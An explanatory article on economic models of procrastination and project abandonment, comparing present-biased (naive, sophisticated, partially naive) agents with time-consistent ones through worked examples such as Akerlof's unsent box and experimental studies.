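# Why people put off and abandon tasks: present-bias models and rational models compared

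## Delay, quitting and the two kinds of agent

People often put off things they mean to do, and they often give up on long projects after putting real work into them. Economists explain this in two main ways. One explanation is present bias, the extra weight a person gives to immediate costs and benefits beyond ordinary discounting of the future. People with present bias often fail to foresee it in themselves, and this failure explains much of their delay and quitting. In the other explanation, a person without present bias wants the same thing at every date, and she delays or quits because costs vary from day to day or because she has learned something new.

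Suppose a woman is thinking of joining a two-month evening course. The first month's assignment takes ten hours and the second month's project takes fifty. Only students who hand in both get the certificate, which she values as much as seventy hours of her time. She joins, does the assignment, and never hands in the project. She has lost ten hours and would have been better off not joining. She may have left the job for which she wanted the certificate, or she may have misjudged the work from the start. Or she may have quit only because the fifty hours of work, which were a month away when she joined, now had to be done.

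### Tasks, delay and abandonment

A task here is work that takes effort to do and brings a benefit later, like writing a paper or mowing a lawn. Many tasks have several stages, each requiring its own effort, and in the hardest cases the person gets no benefit until the last stage is done. The evening course has two stages, and finishing only one brings no benefit.

Delay is any postponement, including the sensible kind, such as waiting to mow the lawn until the grass is dry. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, define procrastination more narrowly. A procrastinator would rather do the task starting today than never do it, and expects to do it, but keeps planning to start soon and then changes her mind when the day comes. They concede that this definition makes it almost a tautology that people who foresee their own behaviour cannot procrastinate. Abandonment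 means putting effort or money into starting a project and then stopping before the reward. Someone who finishes late still collects the reward, even if the delay made the project harder or more expensive.

### Discounting, and a choice that flips

The standard economic model of choice over time is exponential discounting. Let u stand for how good or bad a period is for the person living through it, with effort counting as a negative. In period t she ranks her options by

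Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …

where δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is her patience. Every further period of waiting shrinks a payoff by the same factor.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example of a change of mind that this formula rules out. People choose between seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin suppose that on 1 February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the job off and accept the extra hour. This is a thought experiment, so experiments with real work are needed to find out how many people switch and how strong their present bias is.

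An exponential discounter cannot switch. On 1 February the two dates are 59 and 73 days away, so she compares 7δ⁵⁹ with 8δ⁷³, which is equivalent to comparing 7 with 8δ¹⁴. On 1 April she makes the same comparison, so if she prefers the fifteenth then, she already preferred it in February. She would prefer it only if her daily δ were below about 0.9905. That is very impatient, since at that rate she would count an hour of work a year away as about two minutes of work today.

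The switch becomes possible with one more parameter, β (beta), which also lies between 0 and 1:

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

In quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting, a payoff t periods ahead (t of 1 or more) is multiplied by β times δ to the power t, while today's payoff counts in full. When β equals 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the person has present bias. Suppose she must choose between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours later, with β at 0.8 and δ ignored over so short a span. In February both jobs are in the future, so the seven hours count as 5.6 and the eight as 6.4, and she prefers the seven. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so she puts the job off. Her preference reverses in the same way for any β below seven eighths.

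Decades earlier, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) raised the underlying problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will keep to it if he is free to reconsider and the future turns out exactly as he expected. Strotz proved that, in general, he will only if he discounts at a constant rate. Under a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so he has no reason to revise the plan. The quasi-hyperbolic formula came from Phelps and Pollak (1968), who used it in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* for the weight that one generation gives to its own welfare against that of its descendants. Laibson (1997) applied it to one person's saving over a lifetime in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* and coined the name "quasi-hyperbolic".

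Laibson drew the curve with illustrative values of 0.6 for β and 0.99 for δ, which give weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Moving a cost from today to the next period reduces its weight by about two fifths, and moving it one period further takes off only a hundredth of what is left. The curve is called quasi-hyperbolic because, like a hyperbola, it falls steeply at first and then flattens. The trouble is that the steep part moves along with the calendar. Today, the next two periods have almost the same weight, but once the first of them arrives, the second weighs about two fifths less.

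Strotz's theorem concerns discounting by distance from the present. In his own example, a man may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that preference does not shift as the day approaches. Ericson and Laibson (2018) likewise point out in *Intertemporal Choice* that constant-rate discounting is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. If the weight a person gives to each calendar date does not change as she ages, her plans stay consistent, however odd the weights look. A time-consistent agent is therefore one whose ranking of future options does not change merely because time passes. In the beta-delta formula, this means β equals 1.

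### What a person expects of her later selves

Knowing someone's β is not enough to predict what she will do, because she cannot make next month's choices now. Laibson, like several economists before him, therefore models a person as a series of selves, each of which controls one period and chooses based on what it expects later selves to do. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) adds a parameter for these expectations, the believed β, which is the value a person thinks will govern her future choices.

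A sophisticated person's believed β equals her actual β, so she predicts her present bias exactly. A naive person's believed β is 1, so she expects to have no present bias from tomorrow on, even though she has it today. A partially naive person expects some present bias but less than she will have, so her believed β is between her actual β and 1.

Suppose the woman on the evening course has a β of 0.7, and leave δ out of account. In the first month, the ten hours of work due immediately count in full, and the fifty due the next month count as 0.7 × 50, or 35. The total is 45, and the certificate counts as 0.7 × 70, or 49, so joining is worthwhile provided she will finish. In the second month, the fifty hours count in full against the same 49, so she quits. She therefore joins only if she expects to finish, which requires her to believe that her β is at least 50/70, or about 0.71.

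| Agent | Actual β | Believed β | On the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 | Joins and finishes |
| Sophisticated | 0.7 | 0.7 | Foresees stopping, so does not join |
| Partially naive | 0.7 | 0.8 | Joins, expecting to finish, then stops |
| Naive | 0.7 | 1 | Joins, expecting to finish, then stops |

The sophisticated woman wastes no effort, but she also misses out on a certificate she would have liked to earn. Strotz called her response consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. His other remedy was precommitment, now usually called a commitment device, which is a restriction or penalty that a person chooses in advance to bind her later choices. If the sophisticated woman could arrange a fine worth two hours of her time, due immediately if she didn't deliver the project, she would join and finish. The naive woman sees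 no need for a fine because she expects to finish without one.

The two lower rows of the table assume that a person keeps underestimating her own weakness. This is open to doubt, because someone who quits one course after another has plenty of chances to notice it. O'Donoghue and Rabin say it is central to their analysis that she never fully learns, or that she still underestimates her weakness in each case after coming to see it in general. Ericson and Laibson list the reasons why people fail to learn this about themselves among the field's open questions.

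### Why a time-consistent agent finishes what she starts

The rational agent has a β of 1 and knows it. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a project as a graph in which each point is a state of progress and each arrow is an action with a cost. The agent earns a reward for reaching the last point, where the project is finished. A time-consistent agent adds up the costs along every route, chooses the one with the lowest total cost, and starts only if the reward is at least as large as that total.

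If every cost and the reward are just what she expected, she never abandons a project she has started.

1. Call the cost of her first step c, the cost of the rest of her chosen route R, and the reward V. She sets out only if V is at least c + R.
2. After the first step c is gone, whether she stops or goes on. Stopping brings her nothing more. Going on brings V − R, which by the previous line is at least c, and c is more than zero. She goes on.
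3. She does not change route either. If a cheaper way of finishing existed from where she now stands, it existed when she made her plan, and she would have built it into the plan.
4. The same reasoning holds wherever she next finds herself.

She continues because the reward is as large as before and less work remains, so finishing becomes more worthwhile with every stage she completes. The effort she has already spent is not part of her reason. When she joined the evening course, the certificate had to be worth sixty hours of work to her, but a month later it has to be worth only the remaining fifty.

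Discounting at a constant rate does not disturb the result. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of long-term projects the first stage costs c, the second costs k, and finishing brings a benefit of v in every period from the next one onwards, a stream worth δv/(1 − δ) at the time of finishing. A time-consistent person starts only if

−c + δ[−k + δv/(1 − δ)] ≥ 0.

Since c is a positive cost, the part in square brackets must also be positive. She weighs up that same expression one period later when she decides whether to finish, so if she starts, she will finish. When costs are the same in every period, waiting gives her the same positive gain one period later, discounted by δ, so she either does both stages straight away or never begins. If she knew that costs would be lower on some later day, she might plan to do the work then, and she would follow through.

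With present bias, one step of the proof fails. In the first period, a naive person weighs k against δv/(1 − δ), just as the time-consistent person does, because β shrinks both equally. In the second period, the cost k is immediate and β shrinks only the benefit, so she weighs k against βδv/(1 − δ). She can therefore plan to finish in the first period and choose to stop in the second, although no cost or benefit has changed.

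New information can also lead a perfectly consistent person to abandon a task. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, someone joins a gym, breaks a leg and stops going because the plan no longer makes sense. Ericson and Laibson allow for this by defining people as time-consistent if their preferences for a later date, given a particular state of affairs, are the same in advance as when the date arrives. A time-consistent person can decide in January to exercise in March unless her ankle is twisted, and if it is, she follows her plan by staying at home. Quitting is rational abandonment when, given what she now knows, the expected drawbacks of finishing outweigh the expected benefits.

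"Rational" here means having consistent preferences and correct expectations, not being wise or admirable. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose present and later wishes conflict, so long as he takes the conflict into account. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias" because, they argue, calling the behaviour a bias prejudges it as a mistake.

A rational agent needs correct expectations as much as consistent preferences. Suppose the woman on the course has a β of 1 but believes that the project will take thirty hours, when projects of that kind usually take eighty. She joins, learns in the second month how long it will really take, and quits. She has no present bias, but she is not rational in the economists' sense because her forecast was wrong from the start. Ericson and Laibson name overconfidence about effort and limited memory as possible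 reasons why people underestimate their own procrastination, and neither involves extra weight on the present.

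## The case that present bias makes people put off a single task

Someone with present bias can put off a single task for months while intending every day to do it. The economist George Akerlof worked this out from a failure of his own. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) describes how his friend Joseph Stiglitz visited him during Akerlof's year in India and, because of a limit on hand luggage, left behind a box of clothes for Akerlof to post to the United States. Akerlof expected posting it to take a full day's work. Every morning for more than eight months he "woke up and decided that the next morning would be the day". He eventually sent the box with the luggage of another friend who was going home.

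### The unsent box

Akerlof's own account of the model, reprinted in Socioproctology's *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), has three quantities. Sending the box costs c, the value of a day's work. Each day without the clothes costs Stiglitz x, and Akerlof counts his friend's loss as his own. The box can travel free on a later date, T. Akerlof saw no reason to discount the future. But each morning that day's other business seemed pressing and later business seemed vague, so he overrated the cost of sending the box that day, compared with any other day, by some factor b.

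Suppose he compares sending the box today with sending it tomorrow. Today the work feels like bc. Tomorrow it seems to cost only c, though Stiglitz goes one more day without his clothes, so the total is c + x. The days in transit are the same either way and cancel out. As Kleinberg and Oren show in their version of the story, he waits whenever

(b − 1)c > x.

The left side is the extra burden he feels from acting today, and the right side is what he loses by waiting one day. Neither side depends on the date, so if the inequality holds on the first morning, it holds every morning after. He keeps resolving each day to do the task until around date T − c/x. After that, too few days of use remain to justify the work, and he should wait for the free shipment even if the calculation leaves out present bias.

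In the beta-delta formula b is 1/β, because counting today's cost in full and everything later at β is equivalent to multiplying today's cost by 1/β. Very little present bias is needed to cause the delay. If the job takes eight hours, having the clothes is worth a quarter of an hour a day, and the free shipment comes on day 240, then any β below about 0.97 is enough to leave the box in India until then. Each day's delay loses a quarter of an hour, so by day 240 the losses total sixty hours, compared with the eight hours of work avoided.

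Akerlof argued that each of these decisions is very nearly right, yet together they do serious harm. The result depends on his believing each time that he would act the next day. If he had foreseen all 240 mornings of delay, he would have compared a day's work with sixty lost hours and gone to the post office. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, credit him as the first to think seriously about what naivety implies, although he wrote of "salience", the undue vividness of whatever is near, rather than present bias.

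### Four Saturdays

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin compare how naive, sophisticated and time-consistent people handle the same task. A person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, from mediocre to good to great to one with Johnny Depp, and missing them costs her 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The reward for the report always comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she writes it, so it doesn't affect her choice between Saturdays. The example sets β to one half for people with present bias, and δ to 1.

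The time-consistent person compares the full costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday. The other two compare the full cost of acting now with half the cost they expect if they wait.

| Saturday | Cost of writing it now | Naive person's alternative | Sophisticated person's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 next week, felt as 2.5, so she waits | 5 next week, felt as 2.5, so she waits |
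| 2 | 5 | 8 next week, felt as 4, so she waits | 13 in the last week, felt as 6.5, so she writes it |
| 3 | 8 | 13 next week, felt as 6.5, so she waits | 13 next week, felt as 6.5, so she would wait |
| 4 | 13 | None left, so she writes it | Report already written |

The sophisticated person works backwards. She sees that on the third Saturday she would choose the great film over the report, so if she puts the report off on the second Saturday, she won't write it until the fourth. Even with her present bias, she is unwilling to delay it that long, so she writes it on the second. Knowing this on the first Saturday, she can see the mediocre film without risking a longer delay. The naive person expects each time to write the report the following week, so she keeps putting it off and misses the film she most wanted to see.

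O'Donoghue and Rabin prove two rules for unpleasant tasks. A naive person never acts earlier than a time-consistent one, and a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same β. A sophisticated person may act before or after a time-consistent one. Take a student who has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and she will miss sport on television worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, she gets 9, 10 or 5, and picks Saturday. A sophisticated student with a β of one half knows that when Saturday comes, writing will feel worth 9 − 8 = 1 and leaving it to Sunday will feel worth half of 18 − 13, or 2.5, so she would put it off. On Friday she therefore chooses between 6 − 3 = 3 for writing now and 2.5 for writing on Sunday, and she writes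 the paper that night, a day before the time-consistent student. So people who finish early may have present bias too.

### Small bias, large harm

Whether delay harms someone with conflicting wishes depends on which wishes count. O'Donoghue and Rabin count her long-run wishes, the ones she would have before the task came up, when every cost and reward was still in the future. This amounts to setting β to 1.

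By that standard, a sophisticated person who puts off an unpleasant task loses little if her bias is small. Suppose the best date is t and she leaves the task until s. She knew she would do it at s, so she made one choice, and she must have preferred s at the time:

βvₜ − cₜ < β(vₛ − cₛ).

Rearranged, this means her long-run loss, (vₜ − cₜ) − (vₛ − cₛ), is less than cₜ(1 − β)/β. If β is 0.95, she loses less than a nineteenth of cₜ.

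A naive person with the same β faces no such limit, because she makes the choice again every period. If a job's cost rises by 5 per cent a week, next week's cost counts to her as 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, of this week's, so she puts the job off. She does the same every week, and after a year the job costs more than twelve times what it did at the start. If no cost or reward can exceed X, a sophisticated person's worst possible loss falls to zero as β approaches 1, while a naive person's is 2X, the largest loss possible, for any β below 1.

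For pleasant tasks the order is reversed, and the naive person does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one film, and the films on the four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on the day she sees them. If she is consistent, she waits for the fourth. If she is naive, she also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday the third film is worth 8 and the fourth feels worth only 6.5, so she uses the coupon. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this. She knows that on the second Saturday she would be choosing between 5 now and a film the next week that feels worth 4, and would go. On the first Saturday she is therefore choosing between 3 now and a film the next week that feels worth 2.5, so she uses the coupon on the worst film. Expecting to give in later helped her get the report written, but here it leads her to give in at once.

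Here a small bias can badly hurt the sophisticated person, because each lapse she expects makes the one before it more likely, while the naive person makes a single mistake at the end. O'Donoghue and Rabin advise against taking these extremes too literally. A little uncertainty might stop the sophisticated person's plans from unravelling, and a naive person might eventually notice her habit.

### How long a delay she will tolerate

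Most people are presumably neither wholly naive nor wholly sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* handles the cases in between by finding the longest delay a person would tolerate. If the owner of Akerlof's box has a β of 0.9, eight hours of work today feel to him like about 8.9 hours of work later. Waiting three days would bring the total to eight and three quarter hours, which is less than 8.9, and waiting four days would bring it to nine, which is more. The longest delay he would tolerate is therefore three days.

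If he is sophisticated, he sends the box on any day when he foresees that waiting would delay it by four days or more. For example, he would send it on day 0, day 4 or day 8, and on the days between he would wait because the next sending day is less than four days away. The longest he can delay is three days, so he would not put it off for eight months.

If he is partially naive, his actual β might be 0.9 and his believed β 0.92. He then thinks his future self would tolerate a delay of only two days, so he expects to send the box within three days. He can tolerate three days, so he waits, but he reasons the same way every morning and never sends it. With a believed β of 0.91, he would correctly expect to tolerate three days, and he would eventually send the box rather than wait four. In general, people delay indefinitely when the longest delay they expect to tolerate is at least one period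 shorter than the longest they actually tolerate.

O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that someone close enough to full sophistication will complete any given task worth doing, but that for any degree of naivety there is some such task the person will put off for ever. They concede that "for ever" is a product of their simple model, since in life deadlines arrive and people sometimes see that their plans are futile. Economists often assume full sophistication because it departs least from the standard theory. O'Donoghue and Rabin object to this habit because even slight naivety can completely change the prediction.

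### A better option that stops a good one

The same paper lets people choose among tasks as well as dates. Each task has an immediate cost c and brings a benefit v in every period from the next one on, and a person can do only one of them. She picks the task with the largest total benefit net of cost. Whether she ever does it depends on something else. A naive person facing a single task acts now, and does not leave it to the next period, only if

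c(1 − βδ) ≤ βδv.

This is Akerlof's condition with discounting added. The cost has to be small relative to one period's benefit, and the total benefit over the years does not matter.

Suppose a naive person has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.9. Her first task takes no effort and brings 11 a period. If it is the only one on offer, she does it at once. She is then offered a second task, which takes effort equivalent to 40 and brings 20 a period. Over the long run, the first task is worth 99 and the second is worth 180 − 40, or 140. Today, doing the first task feels worth 59.4 and doing the second feels worth 68, but planning to do the second next period feels worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 140, or 75.6. She makes that plan, makes it again the next period, and never does either task, so she loses the 99 she would have had without the second option.

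Adding a task to her list cannot make a sophisticated person put everything off. If the old list held something worth doing, so does the longer one, and she will do something on it. But O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for anyone even slightly naive, and for any list from which she would have chosen a task, there is another task that would lead her to do nothing if it were added.

Higher stakes do not reliably reduce procrastination. With δ at 0.8, the same person does the free task at once, because the costly one isn't worth the trouble. If both benefits double, she plans to do the costly task instead, keeps putting it off, and does neither. If they double again, the costly task is rewarding enough that she does it straight away. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this pattern matters most for retirement saving. In their example, a person has $10,000 in an account paying 1 per cent and knows of an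 easy alternative paying 6 per cent. Because the money is important, she plans to look for an account paying 6.2 per cent, and she may put off looking for years. Over thirty years, her money would grow to about $57,000 at 6 per cent, compared with about $13,500 at 1 per cent. The 6.2 per cent account would add only about $3,000 more.

A time-consistent person who knows all the costs and rewards in advance can't behave like this, because removing an option she wasn't going to choose never changes her choice among the others. She also never picks a date that is worse in every respect than another she could have had. *Doing It Now or Later* gives an example of a person who does. She can do a job in period 1 for a reward of 1 at no cost, in period 2 for a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, or in period 3 for no reward at a cost of 1. Costs are immediate and rewards come later. If she is naive and her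 β is one half, she waits in period 1, since half of 8 − 5 is more than half of 1. In period 2 she values doing the job at half of 8 minus 5, or −1, and waiting at half of −1, so she waits again. She ends up doing the job in period 3, which has a lower reward and a higher cost than period 1. Economists had usually looked for evidence of present bias in the use of commitment devices, which only people who foresee their weakness would want, but choices like these could also reveal it in naive people. This test doesn't rule out rival explanations of delay in which costs vary unpredictably or news arrives, because in those cases she doesn't know everything in advance.

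### A test with envelopes

A naive person should never do an unpleasant task earlier than a sophisticated person with the same bias. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this in 2015 on students at Royal Holloway, a British university, and found the opposite. Each student had to stuff letters into envelopes at six in the evening on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first Tuesday (roughly 10 minutes of work), 35 on the second (17 minutes) and 60 on the third (30 minutes). Everyone who did it received £8 one week after the last Tuesday, whichever date they chose.

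Cerrone and Lades estimated each student's β from 24 decisions about dividing money between an earlier and a later date, and classed anyone below 0.95 as present-biased. At the start of the study, they had also asked students whether they tended to put off things that needed doing promptly. Present-biased students who said yes counted as sophisticated, and those who said no as naive. The classification did not use data on when students did the work. Of 162 students, 125 gave usable answers.

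| Group | First Tuesday | Second | Third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (18) | 72.2% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Sophisticated (31) | 38.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 9.7% |
| Time-consistent (24) | 50.0% | 29.2% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Future-biased, β above 1.05 (52) | 53.8% | 17.3% | 21.2% | 7.7% |

The difference between the naive and the sophisticated students was statistically significant, and remained so after controlling for sex, age and parents' education. Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains it. Someone who has often procrastinated may have learned that she does so but also become more inclined to do it again, and the habit may outweigh the benefit of knowing about it. Among the sophisticated students, 97 per cent reported having put something off in the past few months, against 56 per cent of the naive ones. Cerrone and Lades did not test the habit explanation directly.

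The result is a problem for the theory, but a smaller one than it seems. The theory compares people with the same β, and these groups differed. The average β was 0.65 among the sophisticated students and 0.75 among the naive ones. The label "naive" is also doubtful, because those students expected on average to do the work on date 1.39 and did it on date 1.44, a fairly accurate prediction. Some of them may have been right when they said that they don't put things off.

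The task also left little room for naive and sophisticated students to behave differently. If effort is proportional to the number of letters, a naive student prefers the second Tuesday to the first only if her β is below 20/35, or about 0.57, and a sophisticated student should act at once unless her β is below a third. A student with the average β of either group should therefore have turned up on the first Tuesday. The trip to the lecture theatre took the same effort every week, which would have made waiting somewhat more tempting, but the theory still does not readily explain why 61 per cent of the sophisticated students put the job off or never did it.

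The problem may lie in the estimates of β, which came from choices about money. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that such choices reveal little about present bias unless people are short of cash, because people need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. More than two fifths of the students came out as future-biased, meaning they were more willing to wait for money when the earlier date was the present, which suggests a good deal of noise. O'Donoghue and Rabin also acknowledge that clean data on how naive people are have been hard to find. Most of the evidence they know of shows only that people are at least somewhat naive, or at least somewhat sophisticated.

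## The case that present bias makes people start projects and not finish them

Someone who puts off a single task forever loses its benefit but wastes no work. On a project with several stages, she may also waste work by doing the early stages and then putting off the last one. O'Donoghue and Rabin worked out how this happens in a 2002 working paper on long-term projects, published as a journal article in 2008.

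The model is the two-stage project from the beginning of the comparison. Starting takes effort c, finishing takes effort k, and a finished project brings a benefit of v in every later period. A person can do at most one stage per period. Both effort levels stay the same over time, there is no deadline, and a half-finished project is worth nothing.

### When a stage is worth doing

Let W stand for δv/(1 − δ), the value of all the later benefits at the time of finishing. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a stage worthwhile if she would rather carry on with the project from today than never complete it. Finishing is worthwhile when

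βW ≥ k,

and starting is worthwhile, if she expects to finish one period later, when

βδ(W − k) ≥ c.

A person with present bias can decide that a project is worth starting and later decide that it isn't worth finishing, as the woman on the evening course did.

A person can waste only a limited amount of work this way. If finishing is not worthwhile, W is less than k/β, and substituting this into the condition for starting gives c < δ(1 − β)k. With a β of 7/8, the work she wastes is less than an eighth of the work she refuses to do. The woman on the course, whose β is 0.7, could have lost at most fifteen hours, and she lost ten. O'Donoghue and Rabin also doubt that this kind of failure matters much, since it does serious harm only when β is well below 1.

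O'Donoghue and Rabin are less interested in people who decide to quit than in those who still think finishing is worthwhile, intend to do it soon, and put it off every day. In the abstract of their 2008 article, they describe their subject as naive procrastination. In ordinary speech, a woman who leaves a course has abandoned it, but a man with half a novel in a drawer who means to get back to it next month would deny that he has abandoned anything. Both have put effort into starting, and neither gets the reward for finishing.

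Records of what people do rarely distinguish projects abandoned partway from tasks never started. Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, followed 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered in a planner app over six weeks. Users completed 49.5 per cent of them, left 18.5 per cent open at the end, and abandoned 32.0 per cent, neither completing them nor carrying them forward. Users abandoned tasks they had broken into subtasks less often than other tasks (23.9 against 32.3 per cent) but left them open more often (30.3 against 18.0 per cent), which would fit people holding on to projects they don't finish. But the logs don't record whether users had begun a task, so many of the abandoned tasks may have involved no wasted work.

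### Why the largest stage decides

Once a naive person has done the first stage, she faces a single task of cost k. Waiting a period loses her one period's benefit, felt as βδv, and lowers the felt cost of the work from k to βδk. The condition for acting at once is therefore the same as before:

k(1 − βδ) ≤ βδv.

Starting works in almost the same way. If she puts off the first stage by a period, the whole project moves back by a period, and she again loses one period's benefit. When δ is very close to 1, both conditions take the same simple form, and a naive person completes the project only if

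c < βv/(1 − β) and k < βv/(1 − β).

O'Donoghue and Rabin focus on this patient case because the later benefits then add up to so much that every stage is worthwhile, and only procrastination can stop her from finishing. Whether she finishes depends on whether the cost of the larger stage is below the threshold, not on the project's total cost or total benefit.

Suppose β is 7/8 and a finished project is worth one hour of her time every day, so v is 1. The threshold is then (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 7 hours. If she also discounts by 0.1% a day, it drops only to about 6.9 hours. Putting off a stage until tomorrow feels to her like 7/8 of the sum of the stage's hours and the one hour of benefit she loses. The table compares three ways of dividing twelve hours of work.

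| Hours in each stage | Starting today or tomorrow feels like | Finishing today or tomorrow feels like | What a naive person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 6 | 6 or 6.125 | 6 or 6.125 | Finishes |
| 4, then 8 | 4 or 4.375 | 8 or 7.875 | Starts and never finishes |
| 8, then 4 | 8 or 7.875 | 4 or 4.375 | Never starts |

The finished project would make up for all twelve hours of work in twelve days. A patient, time-consistent person would do any of the three versions right away, so the order of the stages might help test between the two explanations of quitting. The naive person does best with the even split, because it makes the largest stage as small as possible. If the split has to be uneven, she is better off with the hard stage first, because she then misses the benefit but doesn't waste four hours.

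Giving her part of the benefit at the halfway point makes her less likely to finish. Suppose half of the daily benefit begins after the first six hours of the even project. She still starts, but finishing then adds only half an hour a day, so the threshold for the last stage falls to 3.5 hours. She stops halfway and keeps half of the benefit.

### Four hours today and eight tomorrow

So far the division of the work has been fixed. O'Donoghue and Rabin then suppose that someone has an unpleasant twelve-hour project at work and can divide the time as she likes. She can work on it for at most eight hours a day, so any two-day plan has between four and eight hours of work on the first day.

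With a β of 7/8, a worker counts today's hours in full and tomorrow's as seven eighths. Six hours on each day feels like 11.25 hours in total, eight today and four tomorrow feels like 11.5, and four today and eight tomorrow feels like 11. Each hour she moves to tomorrow makes the total feel an eighth of an hour shorter, so she does four hours and leaves eight. The next day those eight hours count in full, and she never does them. If her employer had insisted on six hours a day, she would have finished.

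Adding options to a procrastinator's list of tasks can help or harm her. Letting a fully naive person choose her own schedule, in the patient case, can only make her more likely to start and less likely to finish. If she can choose only the order of two fixed parts, she does the easy part first. This doesn't change whether she finishes the project, but if she doesn't finish, she is more likely to have wasted some work. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might do better to impose almost any schedule than to let its employees choose.

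This assumes that an hour of work achieves the same on any day. If long sessions are more productive because she takes a while to get going, she has even more reason to plan one long day and leave it until last. If she tires, she plans to split the work more evenly, and being free to set her own schedule can then help her if the one she would otherwise have to follow is more uneven than hers.

In one experiment, students who could choose how to divide their work over several weeks did not leave most of it until last. Akin and Yavaş (2023), in *Elicited Time Preferences and Behavior in Long-Run Projects*, asked students at a Turkish university to spend two hours filling in surveys, spread over three weekly sessions of at most ninety minutes each. They paid a fixed sum a week after a student completed the work, and students had to come in and sign a sheet every week, so finishing early did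 not save a trip. Anyone who discounts the future, with or without present bias, should plan to work thirty minutes and then ninety in the last two sessions. Of the 64 students who finished, only six worked longer in each session than in the one before without skipping any, and 28 worked less each time. The averages were 48, 38 and 34 minutes. Fatigue could have evened out the sessions but could not have made the first the longest. The published version, *Behavior in long‐run projects and elicited time preferences* (2025), also reports the tendency to do more of the work early as a main finding.

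The students did put work off in another sense, since 43 of the 64 worked over five minutes less than they had planned in at least one of the first two sessions. But hardly anyone started and then gave up. Of the twenty who dropped out, seventeen never came to a working session, and the other three signed in at the first one and did not return.

*Task completion without commitment* also found that some people hurry to get unpleasant work done. Of 82 participants, 50 made time-consistent choices in every test, and 29 of those always did the task on the first day when they could, whatever the trade-off in effort. The beta-delta formula fits such behaviour only with a β above 1. Participants had to log in every day and received reminders, so they were not acting early to avoid logging in again or having to remember the task.

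Akin and Yavaş suggest that people may dread having a task hang over them, or fear that something will come up later. Either motive weakens the claim that people who set their own schedules will leave the hardest part for last and then not finish. These motives matter less when the hardest part has to come last, as when a long piece of research must be written up.

### Who wastes the most work

A sophisticated person never starts a project she won't finish, because she foresees whether she will finish it. She may delay briefly, or turn down a project that a time-consistent person would complete, as she did with the evening course. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that she turns down a worthwhile project only if its costs, discounted at δ, are more than β times its benefits. With a β of 7/8, she does every project that costs less than seven eighths of its benefits. A naive person has no such protection,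 with projects or with single tasks.

A partially naive person can do worse than either a fully naive or a fully sophisticated one. If β is still 7/8 and the benefit is still an hour a day, but starting takes eight hours and finishing takes fifteen, a fully naive person never starts, because eight hours is above the seven-hour threshold. She loses only the benefit. A partially naive person might believe her β is 0.885, just above her actual 0.875.

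1. She would put off the eight-hour stage by one day but not by two, and she correctly expects to feel the same tomorrow. On a day when she thinks that waiting would cost her two days, she starts.
2. She would put off the fifteen-hour stage by two days. She believes that her later self would put it off by only one, so she always expects to finish within two days, and she always waits.

She has spent eight hours for nothing. Her partial awareness of her present bias led her to start the project but didn't get her to finish it. A fully sophisticated person with the same β would complete it.

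O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, however much work it takes to start a project, there is some amount of finishing work and some benefit that will lead a person even slightly naive about her present bias to start and never finish. For example, a fully naive person with a β of 7/8 wastes a thousand hours if starting takes 1,000 hours, the last stage takes 1,100, and the finished project is worth 150 hours a day to her. She keeps putting off any stage that takes more than 1,050 hours, so she does the first stage and never does the last. The example is extreme because the benefit has to grow with the waste. On a two-stage project, a fully naive person with this β never wastes more than seven days' worth of the benefit she was working for.

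That limit disappears on longer projects, which later models treat in detail. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention a project with a thousand days of effort 8 followed by one day of effort 16. If the finished project is worth 2 a day to the same naive person, she puts off any day's work that takes more than 14 units of effort, so she can put in the thousand days and never do the last one.

### Doing the first half again and again

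The waste can also recur. Suppose a naive person with the same β has six separate projects, each taking four hours to start and thirty to finish, and each worth an hour a day when finished. A time-consistent person would finish each one before starting the next. The naive person starts four. With that many unfinished, she would lose enough by waiting that she finishes one. She then starts the fifth, finishes another, starts the sixth, and does nothing more, so she has finished two projects and left four unfinished. If she had had only four projects, she would have started them all and finished none.

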